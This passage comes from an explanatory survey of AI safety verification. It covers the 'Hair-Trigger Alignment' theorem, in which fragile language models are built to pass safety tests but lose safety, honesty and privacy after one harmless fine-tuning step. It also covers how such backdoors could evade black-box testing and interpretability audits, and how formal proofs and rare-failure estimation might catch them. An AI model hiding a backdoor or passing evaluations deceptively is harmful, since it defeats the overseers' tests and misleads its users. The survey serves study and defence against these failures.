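| Lopsided | (10, 0.1) | (0.1, 10) | (9.99, −0.9) | −8.99x |

The balanced model moves slightly towards the target, while the lopsided one goes far past it. This depends on the step size. With a step of 0.001, the balanced model would end at about 0.998x and the lopsided one at about 0.9x.

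Large networks offer many more ways to change the weights without changing the function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys them. One is to swap two neurons along with their connections, which doesn't affect later training either. Some kinds of rescaling also preserve the outputs but can change how the network trains later. For example, the scores in an attention layer depend on the product of two weight matrices, so multiplying one matrix by 10 and dividing the other by 10 leaves every output unchanged.

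In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) rescaled real networks in this way. Engineers sometimes shrink a model by removing the attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) with the smallest gradients. Kim made two versions of a sentiment classifier that gave identical predictions, then used this method to remove 22 heads from each. Four of the removed heads differed between the versions. Afterwards, one version was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, which is close to guessing.

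### Alignment before and after an update

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, turn this into a theorem about safety tests. They start with a set O of forbidden pairs (x, y), such as a request for bomb-making instructions and a reply that provides them. A model is statically aligned if

f_θ(x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O.

They then take a set V of training examples and update the weights once,

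θ₊ = θ − α∇L(θ; V),

where L is the loss and α the step size. The model has post-update alignment for V if the updated model also avoids every pair in O, whatever the step size. Static alignment is a population-level claim about the function. Post-update alignment is a weight-level claim, because the gradient depends on how the weights produce the function. It is also a minimal requirement, since fine-tuning usually takes many steps.

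Under mild technical conditions, the theorem holds for any non-empty O and V, even if V is entirely harmless and unrelated to O. A model's alignment before an update does not imply that it will be aligned afterward, and no black-box test can certify that it will be, even with unlimited queries.

The proof writes the network's last layer as a product of two matrices, W₂W₁, and inserts an invertible matrix A:

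W₁′ = AW₁ and W₂′ = W₂A⁻¹, so W₂′W₁′ = W₂A⁻¹AW₁ = W₂W₁.

Every output stays the same. Suppose the update then uses one example u, on which the model's output is too high by e. After a step of size η, the output on some other input x₀ is

f₊(x₀) = f(x₀) − ηe[‖W₂′‖²(u·x₀) + (W₁′u)·(W₁′x₀)] + η²e²f(u)(u·x₀).

Only the part in square brackets depends on A. In the two-weight example, this part equals w₂² + w₁², which is 2 for the balanced model and 100.01 for the lopsided one. Bakman and colleagues prove that, with at least two hidden units, someone can choose A to give f₊(x₀) any desired value, including a forbidden one. A tester who sees only outputs cannot tell whether anyone has done this.

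This goes further than Santos-Grueiro's proof because the models here behave the same on every input. The models in that proof behave differently on some untested inputs, so a tester with unlimited time could tell them apart.

Each additional forbidden answer adds an equation that A has to satisfy. Adding hidden units provides more unknowns to solve for, so the number of forbidden answers that a layer can hide and one update can release grows in proportion to the number of hidden units.

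### One harmless step in a language model

Bakman and colleagues also built fragile versions of two small language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, meant to pass ordinary tests but fail after one gradient step on 32 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers. They measured safety on AdvBench's harmful requests, honesty by accuracy on trivia questions, and privacy by how much the models revealed about invented authors whose details they were supposed to have forgotten. The table gives each score before and after the step.

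| Model | Safe replies | Correct trivia answers | Leakage of forgotten facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 97.5% → 97.3% | 58.8% → 58.2% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama, fragile | 95.4% → 8.5% | 54.9% → 6.2% | 0% → 100% |
| Mistral, original | 85.2% → 80.9% | 63.5% → 67.2% | 12.5% → 15% |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8% → 4.4% | 61.4% → 12.6% | 0% → 100% |

Lower accuracy on trivia could just mean that the update damaged the model, although its example answers look like deliberate falsehoods. The privacy result is harder to explain as damage, because the fragile models still answered questions about real authors and world facts roughly as well as before.

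More training did not quickly repair the fragile Llama model. After 200 steps on the same Alpaca examples, it still gave safe replies to only 18.5% of AdvBench's requests.

The kind of training data mattered a lot. One step on Alpaca examples that the team had not used in building the model cut Llama's safe replies to 9.4%, and one step on Dolly, another instruction dataset, cut them to 22.3%. The failure hardly appeared after a step on school maths problems, when 92.3% of replies were safe. But a different fragile Llama, built for a step ten times as large, did fail after training on maths problems, and its average harmfulness on AdvBench rose from 1.03 to 4.85 on a scale from 1 to 5.

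To test the prediction about size, the team fitted Llama with adapters that had different numbers of trainable weights and measured how many random strings it could hide until an update revealed them. The number rose roughly in line with adapter size. This supports the theorem, but all the adapters were for one 3-billion-parameter model, so the experiment did not compare small models with large ones.

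### What a built example says about ordinary models

The fragile language models scored differently from the originals before the update, so a thorough enough black-box test might have distinguished them. Bakman and colleagues reply that a developer could train a fragile model to behave well on any fixed benchmark. This is a fair answer for public benchmarks but a weaker one for tests the developer has never seen.

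They do not claim that ordinary training produces fragility this extreme, and their controls suggest that it usually doesn't, since the same step barely changed the original models.

Theory also gives reason to doubt that a model would become lopsided by accident. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* that gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers in many common networks. In the two-weight example, w₁² − w₂² therefore never changes. It is 0 for the balanced model and 99.99 for the lopsided one, so training that starts from small weights would not arrive at (10, 0.1). Real training takes larger steps, but Kim's measurements support the same conclusion. Balancing the paired matrices in eight public text and image models required scaling factors between 0.837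 and 1.077, whereas the lopsided model needs a factor of 10.

Kim points out that some tools for compressing models rescale neighbouring layers on purpose. A cautious developer could rebalance the weights before training, which would turn (10, 0.1) back into (1, 1) without changing any output. This would probably not repair the fragile language models, because their fragility came from training, not from a simple rescaling.

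Milder failures after harmless updates occur in ordinary models. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) examines guard models, which screen text for harmful content, and reports that fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset raised the success rate of attacks from 9.2% to 17.1%. But in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), safety generally fell during the first two passes through the training data and then recovered, and one model ended up safer than it began.

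In the most worrying case, a publisher deliberately builds a fragile model and releases its weights. This would resemble a backdoor triggered by a training step, and customers would trigger it themselves by fine-tuning the model for their own work.

### Testing updated copies

An evaluator with the weights, or with permission to fine-tune, can update copies of the model and test those. Let u be one possible update, meaning a choice of training data, step size and number of steps, and let U be a distribution over the updates that people are likely to make. If B equals 1 when an updated copy fails a safety test, the quantity to estimate is

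p_U = Pr[B(model after update u) = 1], for u drawn from U.

The question about the weights is now a question about a population of updates rather than prompts. The same calculation applies, but ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence now takes 299 rounds of training without a failure, each using an independently drawn update and followed by a full safety test.

The reliability of the result depends on which updates U includes. An evaluator who updated the fragile Llama model only on maths problems would have seen almost no change. Suppose instead that a tenth of customers train on general instructions and the rest on maths. If every instruction update causes a failure, 30 updated copies drawn from that mixture have a 96% chance of including at least one failure.

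One copy per dataset may also be too few. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that safety scores varied surprisingly after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up.

Evaluators can take updates from *TamperBench* (2026), a standard collection of harmless and hostile fine-tuning methods, with tests of safety and ability to run afterwards. Evaluators can also learn about the unaltered model from altered copies. According to *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), the success of some attacks on a model's weights or activations correlates with the success of held-out prompt attacks.

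A company that controls all the updates can take the simpler option of testing each new version before anyone uses it. Once the weights are public, nobody can test every copy.

### Whether a goal is a fact of this kind

Marks and colleagues defined an objective by how a model behaves across many settings. On this behavioural view of goals, two models that would act alike on every input have the same goals. On a structural view, having a goal also depends on how the model produces its behaviour, for instance on whether it represents some outcome and picks actions because they lead to it. Two models could then have different goals even if they would act alike on every input.

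Philosophers have had much the same dispute about intelligence. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagines a machine that replies sensibly in any typed conversation of up to an hour. A typist can produce only finitely many strings in that time, so a huge team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. The machine finds a listed conversation that begins with what the two sides have typed so far and prints the next line. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. The list would need more entries than there are particles in the universe, but Block replies that a claim about what intelligence is has to hold for any logically possible machine.

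Block also discusses an older argument that applies directly to desires. Someone who wants an ice cream will reach for one only if they recognise it and have no stronger reason to refuse. The effect of a desire depends on the person's other beliefs and desires, so different combinations can lead to the same behaviour. A model that wants to help users might act exactly like one that wants power and believes that helping users is always the best way to get it. A defender of the behavioural view can answer that some input would change this belief and make the second model act differently. If no possible input would do so, it is less clear what we add by saying that the model's goal is power.

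*Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, reveals its lack of intelligence, so the example actually supports a form of behaviourism. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) objects to the assumption that programmers must think up the replies. If scientists had a computer model of a human mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into a table. The table would be an optimised version of the original program, and McDermott sees no reason to deny that it has whatever mental states the original had.

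A language model with a maximum input length is a good case for McDermott's argument, since a computer could in principle run it on every input and store the scores in a table. The table has all the model's goals on the behavioural view, but may have none on a structural view. Anyone who holds a structural view has to say which internal differences count. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that networks that compute the same function can have different hidden activations. Some of these differences come only from renumbering the neurons, which could hardly change a model's goals. Block admits that he has no full account of what kind of processing intelligence requires, and the same difficulty arises for goals.

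A behaviourist could count a model's response to training as part of its potential behaviour. The balanced and lopsided models would then behave differently, and so would the network and its table. A gradient step on one answer stored in the table changes only that answer, while the same step in the network also changes its answers to many other inputs. The two sides would then disagree only about models that act alike now and would still act alike after any update.

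## Describing and proving what a network does on every input

A table of a language model's outputs on every input would settle any question about its behaviour, but no computer could finish writing one. Formal verification instead uses the weights to prove that a stated property holds for every input in a large set. For the toy program, this took four readable lines and two tests, but for a neural network, software has to analyse the weights.

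### Proving a property of a small network

A verifier takes a network f_θ, a set R of inputs, and a property φ that a computer can check for any given input and output. It tries to prove that

φ(x, f_θ(x)) is true for every x in R.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues did this with a program called Reluplex, for networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons. One property was that when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit. (A low score counts in an option's favour.)

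The neurons were ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Once it is fixed which neurons are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear formula, which is easy to check. An exact solver works through these on/off combinations and skips the ones it can rule out. With n neurons there can be 2^n combinations, so this can take an extremely long time.

A network with two neurons is small enough to check by hand:

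h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

Let both inputs lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and let the property be y ≤ 1.5. If only h₁ is on, y = x₁ − x₂, and if only h₂ is on, y = x₂ − x₁. Either way, y is at most 1. If both are off, y is 0. They can't both be on, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. These cases cover every input in this range, so the property is proved for infinitely many inputs.

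Interval bound propagation is faster but cruder. It replaces every number in the network with a range:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ | −1 to 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 0 to 1 |
| y | 0 to 2 |

The upper limit of 2 is above 1.5, so the result is inconclusive. The ranges are correct, but they don't record that h₁ and h₂ are never positive together. Using intervals can therefore leave a true claim unproved, although it never proves a false one.

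One remedy is to cut the square of inputs into quarters and bound y in each separately. Where x₁ is at least 0.5 and x₂ is at most 0.5, h₂ must be 0, so y is at most 1. Where both inputs are below 0.5, each neuron is at most 0.5, so y is again at most 1. The other two quarters follow by symmetry, which completes the proof. But halving the range of every input in a network with d inputs makes 2^d boxes, far too many to check for an image or a long prompt.

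Another remedy is to carry lines through the network instead of numbers. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. With z = x₁ − x₂, this gives

y ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1,

because the two z's cancel. Tools such as α-β-CROWN use bounds of this kind, and can also split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose.

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) used interval bounds to try to prove that a trained network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons outputs at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. The method proved this for boxes covering up to 49% of that region, but was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. For the whole region, it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002.

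Agarwal treats this as a case of a fast method failing to certify a safe system. But the network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so the property may have been false somewhere in the region, in which case no method should have certified it. An exact solver could have determined whether it was. The 32 neurons divide the plane of inputs along at most 32 lines, which cut it into at most 529 pieces, far fewer than the 4.3 billion on-off patterns that 32 neurons might seem to allow.

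### Why "is not deceptive" is not yet a property

Verifiers have handled networks far larger than this. In a 2022 competition, they checked an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but each proof covered only slight changes to the pixels of one picture. Agarwal considers exact verification practical for moderate-sized components, such as embedded controllers and classifiers with a limited range of inputs.

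Language models are hard to verify for reasons besides their size. The ways of rewording a question can't be described as simply as slight changes to an image, which only require a range of values for each pixel. The property to be proved must also be a formula about numbers, such as "After any of these ten prompts, the token 'yes' never has the highest score." Whether a reply is deceptive depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to make the reader believe, and nobody knows how to write either as a formula in the token scores.

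A developer could attach a second network that judges replies and run the verifier on both networks together. A successful proof would show that the second network never flags a reply, even one it should flag. The developer could instead define belief as what a probe detects in the activations, but the proof would then be only as reliable as the probe, and probes have often failed on new kinds of lies.

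Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that intentions are not directly observable and that people can easily reconstruct them afterwards. Großmann accepts that narrow targets are different because a developer can specify that an agent may take only approved actions. Proving that an agent follows this rule would be valuable, although the agent could still use approved actions to mislead someone.

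### Agarwal's trilemma

Suppose, then, that someone has defined alignment mathematically. Agarwal gives each system a score A* between 0 and 1 and calls it aligned if the score is at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerance. A verifier that judges such systems could have three desirable qualities:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it certifies every aligned system, over the full range of inputs.
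- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model.

The trilemma is that no verifier can have all three. Any two are possible:

| Quality given up | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Exact solvers | Correct verdicts, after a possibly exponential wait |
| Completeness | Bound propagation | Fast proofs for a limited region of inputs |
| Soundness | Benchmark or reward scores | A fast verdict that can be wrong |

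Part of the argument comes from the theory of computation. If someone claims that a particular input breaks a property, the claim is easy to check by running the network on that input. Yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly in this way belong to the class NP. Katz and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks and linear properties, asking whether any input breaks the property is NP-complete. ReLUs can imitate logic gates, so a network can encode a logic puzzle and cross a limit only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

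"No input breaks the property" is the opposite claim, and belongs to a class called coNP. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete even when some error is allowed. Most computer scientists expect that the hardest claims in coNP have no short proofs in general. So even for someone who has all the weights, showing that no input breaks the property may take an enormous proof, whereas an input that does break it is always a short proof that the property can fail.

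The problem is worse for systems that can run any program. A system might run some program P to the end and then give an unsafe reply. It is unsafe exactly if P ever finishes, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every P, however much time it has. Rice's theorem shows that every non-trivial property of what a program computes is also undecidable, where non-trivial means that some programs have the property and others don't.

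Agarwal acknowledges that this does not apply to deployed language models, which have a fixed maximum input length and finite precision. The relevant barrier for these models is NP-hardness. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, likewise notes that the safety of a single fixed, finite system is decidable, though deciding it may be impractical.

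Rice's theorem also covers only properties of the function a program computes. Gumbau Mezquita argues that all properties relevant to alignment are of this kind, because safety is about what a system does. Post-update alignment is an exception, since two models that compute the same function can differ in how aligned they are after an update.

### A verifier that may read the weights

The rest of Agarwal's argument is statistical. A fast verifier can make only finitely many queries, and Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of queries there are an aligned and a misaligned system that answer all of them identically. The verifier must give both systems the same verdict. A sound verifier must therefore reject both, so it is not complete. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption, as it does in the indistinguishability theorem for behavioural tests.

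Agarwal illustrates this with systems that have a single parameter θ between 0 and 1:

f_θ(x) = 1 if x > θ, and 0 otherwise.

A system is aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the inputs between 0 and 1, which means θ ≤ 0.05. So the system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and the one with θ = 0.06 is not. They differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a verifier that never queries that interval can't tell them apart.

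But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, and here the system is one number. A verifier that reads θ and compares it with 0.05 is sound, complete and fast. Even a verifier limited to queries does nearly as well with the single query x = 0.05. The query returns 1 if θ is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so the verdict is right for every system except the one with θ exactly 0.05. Agarwal also proves that n queries must miss a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, but the proof chooses the boundary between aligned and misaligned after fixing the queries, whereas a real verifier would have the boundary before choosing its queries.

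Agarwal claims that the statistical barrier would survive even if P equalled NP, meaning every problem in NP could be solved quickly. This claim has the same gap. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could decide any linear property of a ReLU network on a bounded region from the network's weights. It would be sound, complete and tractable there without needing queries.

The statistical theorem therefore limits only black-box evidence. The hardness results do apply to verifiers that have the weights, but they concern the worst network anyone could build. As Großmann says, they do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. A trained network could be much easier to verify than the worst case, as the 529 pieces of Agarwal's own network suggest, or it could be too complex for any known method, and the theorems don't show which.

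Despite these objections, Agarwal's practical recommendation still holds that anyone making a safety claim should state which of the three qualities their method lacks, which inputs or error rate the guarantee covers, and what falls outside it.

### Compact proofs

If a particular network is easier to verify than the worst case, the reason must be in how it works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that output the largest number in a short list.

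There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but requires no understanding of how it works and would take far too much compute for longer lists. A shorter proof uses the mechanism. These models attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. For each possible largest number, we can calculate the least attention it could receive and the most that the other numbers could distort the output. If the model would still give the right answer under those conditions, it is correct on every list with that maximum.

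Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds on accuracy. A proof's length and the tightness of its bound can therefore be used to measure how well someone understands a model.

They called the main obstacle compounding structureless errors. A real model's weights contain many small irregularities that no explanation accounts for. A proof has to assume that their combined effect is as bad as possible, just as interval bounds assumed that h₁ and h₂ could both reach 1. In a model with many layers, these worst-case errors compound from layer to layer until the bound is useless.

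Later in 2024, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the method to small networks that combine rearrangements of five objects (*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*). Their proof ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Explanations from earlier research gave no useful guarantee, although researchers had found them convincing.

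This makes a proof a severe test of an explanation, and interpretability research needs severe tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several standard methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish.)

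A bound on accuracy is still a weak guarantee about rare behaviour. A proof that a model is right on at least 95% of the 16.8 million lists allows errors on up to about 839,000 of them, and a single one is enough for a backdoor.

### Splitting the weights into parts

A proof that uses a large model's mechanism would need a description of the whole mechanism. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the goal as reading a network the way people read a computer program, with an account of each part that holds in every context. Attribution graphs don't provide such an account, because each describes one prompt.

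Parameter decomposition looks for the parts in the weights. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ,

and train a second function that gives each piece c an importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1 on each input x. They then multiply every piece by

m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) · r_c,

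where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays intact, while a piece with importance 0 can shrink by any amount. Training requires the pieces to add up to the original weights and the output to stay nearly the same whatever the random numbers are, and it penalises importance. The aim is for each input to need only a few pieces, so that each piece does one identifiable job.

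The pieces add up to the network's weights, so they must include the weights of any backdoor. But each piece's importance is computed from a sample of inputs. If no input in the sample contains the trigger, the pieces that implement the backdoor may look unnecessary, so an auditor would also have to examine pieces that seem useless.

The work on attribution graphs found that many of the largest connections join features that are never active together. Turner and colleagues call a connection an "interference weight" if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it affected the output and whether the effect was helpful. Removing interference weights would make a network much easier to read, but with the same risk of discarding a connection that matters only when a rare trigger appears.

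### The dispute over neurons

The simplest way to divide a network into parts would be by neuron. For years most researchers thought this was hopeless. Anthropic (2023) judged that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also held that networks do not naturally divide into neurons. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons has to use the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

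Evidence against this view accumulated during 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. Neurons gave as compact a description as sparse autoencoders did.

In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic examples. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata argues that much of what looks like a mixture is one job that has expanded. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

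Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He warns that its percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) followed with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these blocks to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%.

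They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given only the description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. But the test used random text for comparison, and a vague description can pass such a test. For example, "American places" would pick out most passages about Colorado. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

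Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, used a different measure in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about cracking passwords, where a well-known tool is called John the Ripper, and one asking who wrote one of the Gospels. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still have several functions, as long as it performs them at different times.

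Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, adds evidence from parameter decomposition. VPD, a recent version of the method, found fewer active pieces in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If the blocks contained many more mechanisms than neurons, VPD should have found more pieces.

### How much the descriptions cover

Critics doubt that this amounts to understanding a model. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC said that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood. Hilton and Cammarata are probably measuring different things. Predicting a model's behaviour requires knowing how its neurons work together as well as what each one responds to.

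*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of dropping weak activations on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models therefore give an auditor more to read for each token, even though they need a smaller share of their neurons.

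An average over ordinary text also reveals little about rare behaviour. Suppose a model's loss is 2 nats per token, so that a 2.9% rise is 0.058 nats. If a trigger affects one token in a million, and the simplified model does so badly on those tokens that its loss is 10 nats higher on each, the average rises by only 0.00001 nats. The simplified model could lose the backdoor entirely and still pass the test, because this rise is nearly 6,000 times smaller than 0.058. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues more generally that the choice of test prompts matters because researchers wanted interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations.

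A partial description can still help an audit. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also found that most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it instead. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

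Anthropic has moved away from trying to describe whole networks. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into components. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of particular misbehaviour and detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words.

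## Estimating rare failures from the weights

Anthropic's team wanted a description of the network that people could read. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also wants a complete account of a network, but one that people don't need to understand. It wants an algorithm that calculates from the weights how often a model will fail. This estimate would be weaker than a proof because it could be wrong. But a proof has to hold even if the network's small irregularities combine in the worst possible way, whereas an estimate can be based on the assumption that they are random and that most of them cancel out.

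### Probabilities too small to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies low probability estimation, which means estimating a failure rate too small to show up in a sample. A sample with no failures looks the same whether the true rate is 10^−10 or 10^−20, but the difference matters if an attacker later makes the rare inputs common.

Wu and Hilton used small transformers with one, two or four layers and gave them short inputs of random tokens, such as English words or hexadecimal digits. The "failure" was one particular token getting the highest score. They measured each token's true probability of this with 2^32 (4.3 billion) runs per model and kind of input, then picked tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

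One of Wu and Hilton's approaches was importance sampling. They drew inputs from a distribution altered to favour the target token, then reweighted the results to correct for the change. One version adjusted the token probabilities at each position separately. Another took a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time. Angell and colleagues later applied the same kind of reweighting to a model's outputs.

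Importance sampling needs to find at least one input that produces the target. For a cryptographic hash function, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

The other approach extrapolates from activations and doesn't need an input that produces the target token. It records the last activations on n ordinary inputs and splits each into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. Pairing every first part with every remainder gives n² artificial activations, up to 4.3 billion from 65,536 real ones. The estimate is the share of these that produce the target. This assumes that the two parts are independent, but the method guarantees only that they are uncorrelated.

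Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

### Splitting a rare event into levels

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, got a different ranking with the same models and kinds of input. Their own method breaks one rare event into a series of commoner ones. Let s be the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so the target wins when s reaches 0. For rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to 0,

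Pr[s ≥ 0] = Pr[s ≥ L₁] × Pr[s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁] × …

The method starts with 2,000 activations, sets the first level so that 40% of them lie above it, and discards the rest. It copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again, moves each copy at random without letting it fall below the level, and repeats. Each round multiplies the estimate by about 0.4, so estimating a probability of 10^−9 takes about 23 rounds.

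They also changed the scoring. Wu and Hilton's measure was infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton had first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. If q is the true probability and p the estimate, the new measure is based on

loss = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p.

A further weighting makes the same relative error cost about the same at any level of rarity. The small number ε keeps the loss finite when p is 0, and α sets the price of underestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs about the same as one ten times too high, and at larger values it costs more. The measure is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting an honest best estimate gives the best expected score. These are the average losses at α = 1.5, where lower is better:

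| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 455.9 | 453.0 | 380.2 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 225.3 | 443.0 | 706.7 |
| Recombined activations | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 |
| Adaptive levels | 17.3 | 50.8 | 27.6 |

Importance sampling came last because it often found no input that triggered the failure and returned zero. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug that had made the recombination method look worse in 2024. At α = 2, recombination did best on all three models because it tends to overestimate. The right method therefore depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm would do more harm.

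The adaptive method took 300 to 400 times as long per token as recombination. Its lead at α = 1.5 also became less consistent without the rarest tokens, whose "true" probabilities are themselves uncertain. (A probability of 10^−9 produces only about four successes in 2^32 runs.)

A bigger weakness is that the method explores a distribution fitted to real activations, so its estimates depend on how fast that distribution's tails are assumed to fall. In a small check with 12 tokens on hexadecimal inputs, a fit with heavy tails gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 8% of the tokens. With a normal distribution, this rose to 92%. The method may also visit some activations that no text could produce.

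### Deduction instead of extrapolation

Both activation methods assume that activations on rare inputs follow the same pattern as those on common inputs. A backdoor could break this assumption, because its trigger might produce activations unlike any in the sample. ARC therefore wants mechanistic estimates, meaning estimates of a model's average behaviour deduced from its weights rather than extrapolated from sampled outputs.

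ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose that an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, that each holds for one input in a million, and that the structure of the model shows them to be independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18.

If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with probability 10^−6, sampling would take about 10^18 runs to find it. About three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, but the conditions' independence has to be established from the model's structure. If the conditions always held together, the true probability of failure would be 10^−6, a trillion times higher.

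A mechanistic estimator also uses test results differently from a sampler. Suppose a function takes n bits as input, a rough analysis suggests an average output of 0, and 100 tested inputs all give 1. A sampler will report an average of 1. According to ARC, a mechanistic estimator should report 100/2^n, because the tests establish the output for only those 100 inputs and the analysis gives no reason to expect the same from the others. With 30 bits, that is about one in ten million. This answer is badly wrong if the function always returns 1, but ARC believes that such a function would have a short explanation, and that an estimator given the explanation would answer 1.

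For the toy program with one bad string, a million clean tests would only bound the failure rate at about three in a million. Reading the code gives the exact rate, 26^−8 (about 5 × 10^−12), without any tests.

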